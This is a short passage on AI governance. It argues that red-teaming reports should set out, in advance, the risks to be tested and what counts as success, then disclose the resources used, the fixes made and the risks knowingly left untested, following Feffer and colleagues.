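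Red-teaming probably does more than a published policy to change a model, at least where testers have time, deep access and freedom to choose their targets. A bare statement that red-teaming took place is worth much less. Feffer and colleagues suggest that developers decide beforehand which risks to test for and what would count as success, then report the resources they used, what they fixed and which significant risks they knowingly left untested. If a developer kept the list of untested risks general, it could publish the list without helping attackers much, and readers could far more easily spot a test whose narrow scope suited the developer.
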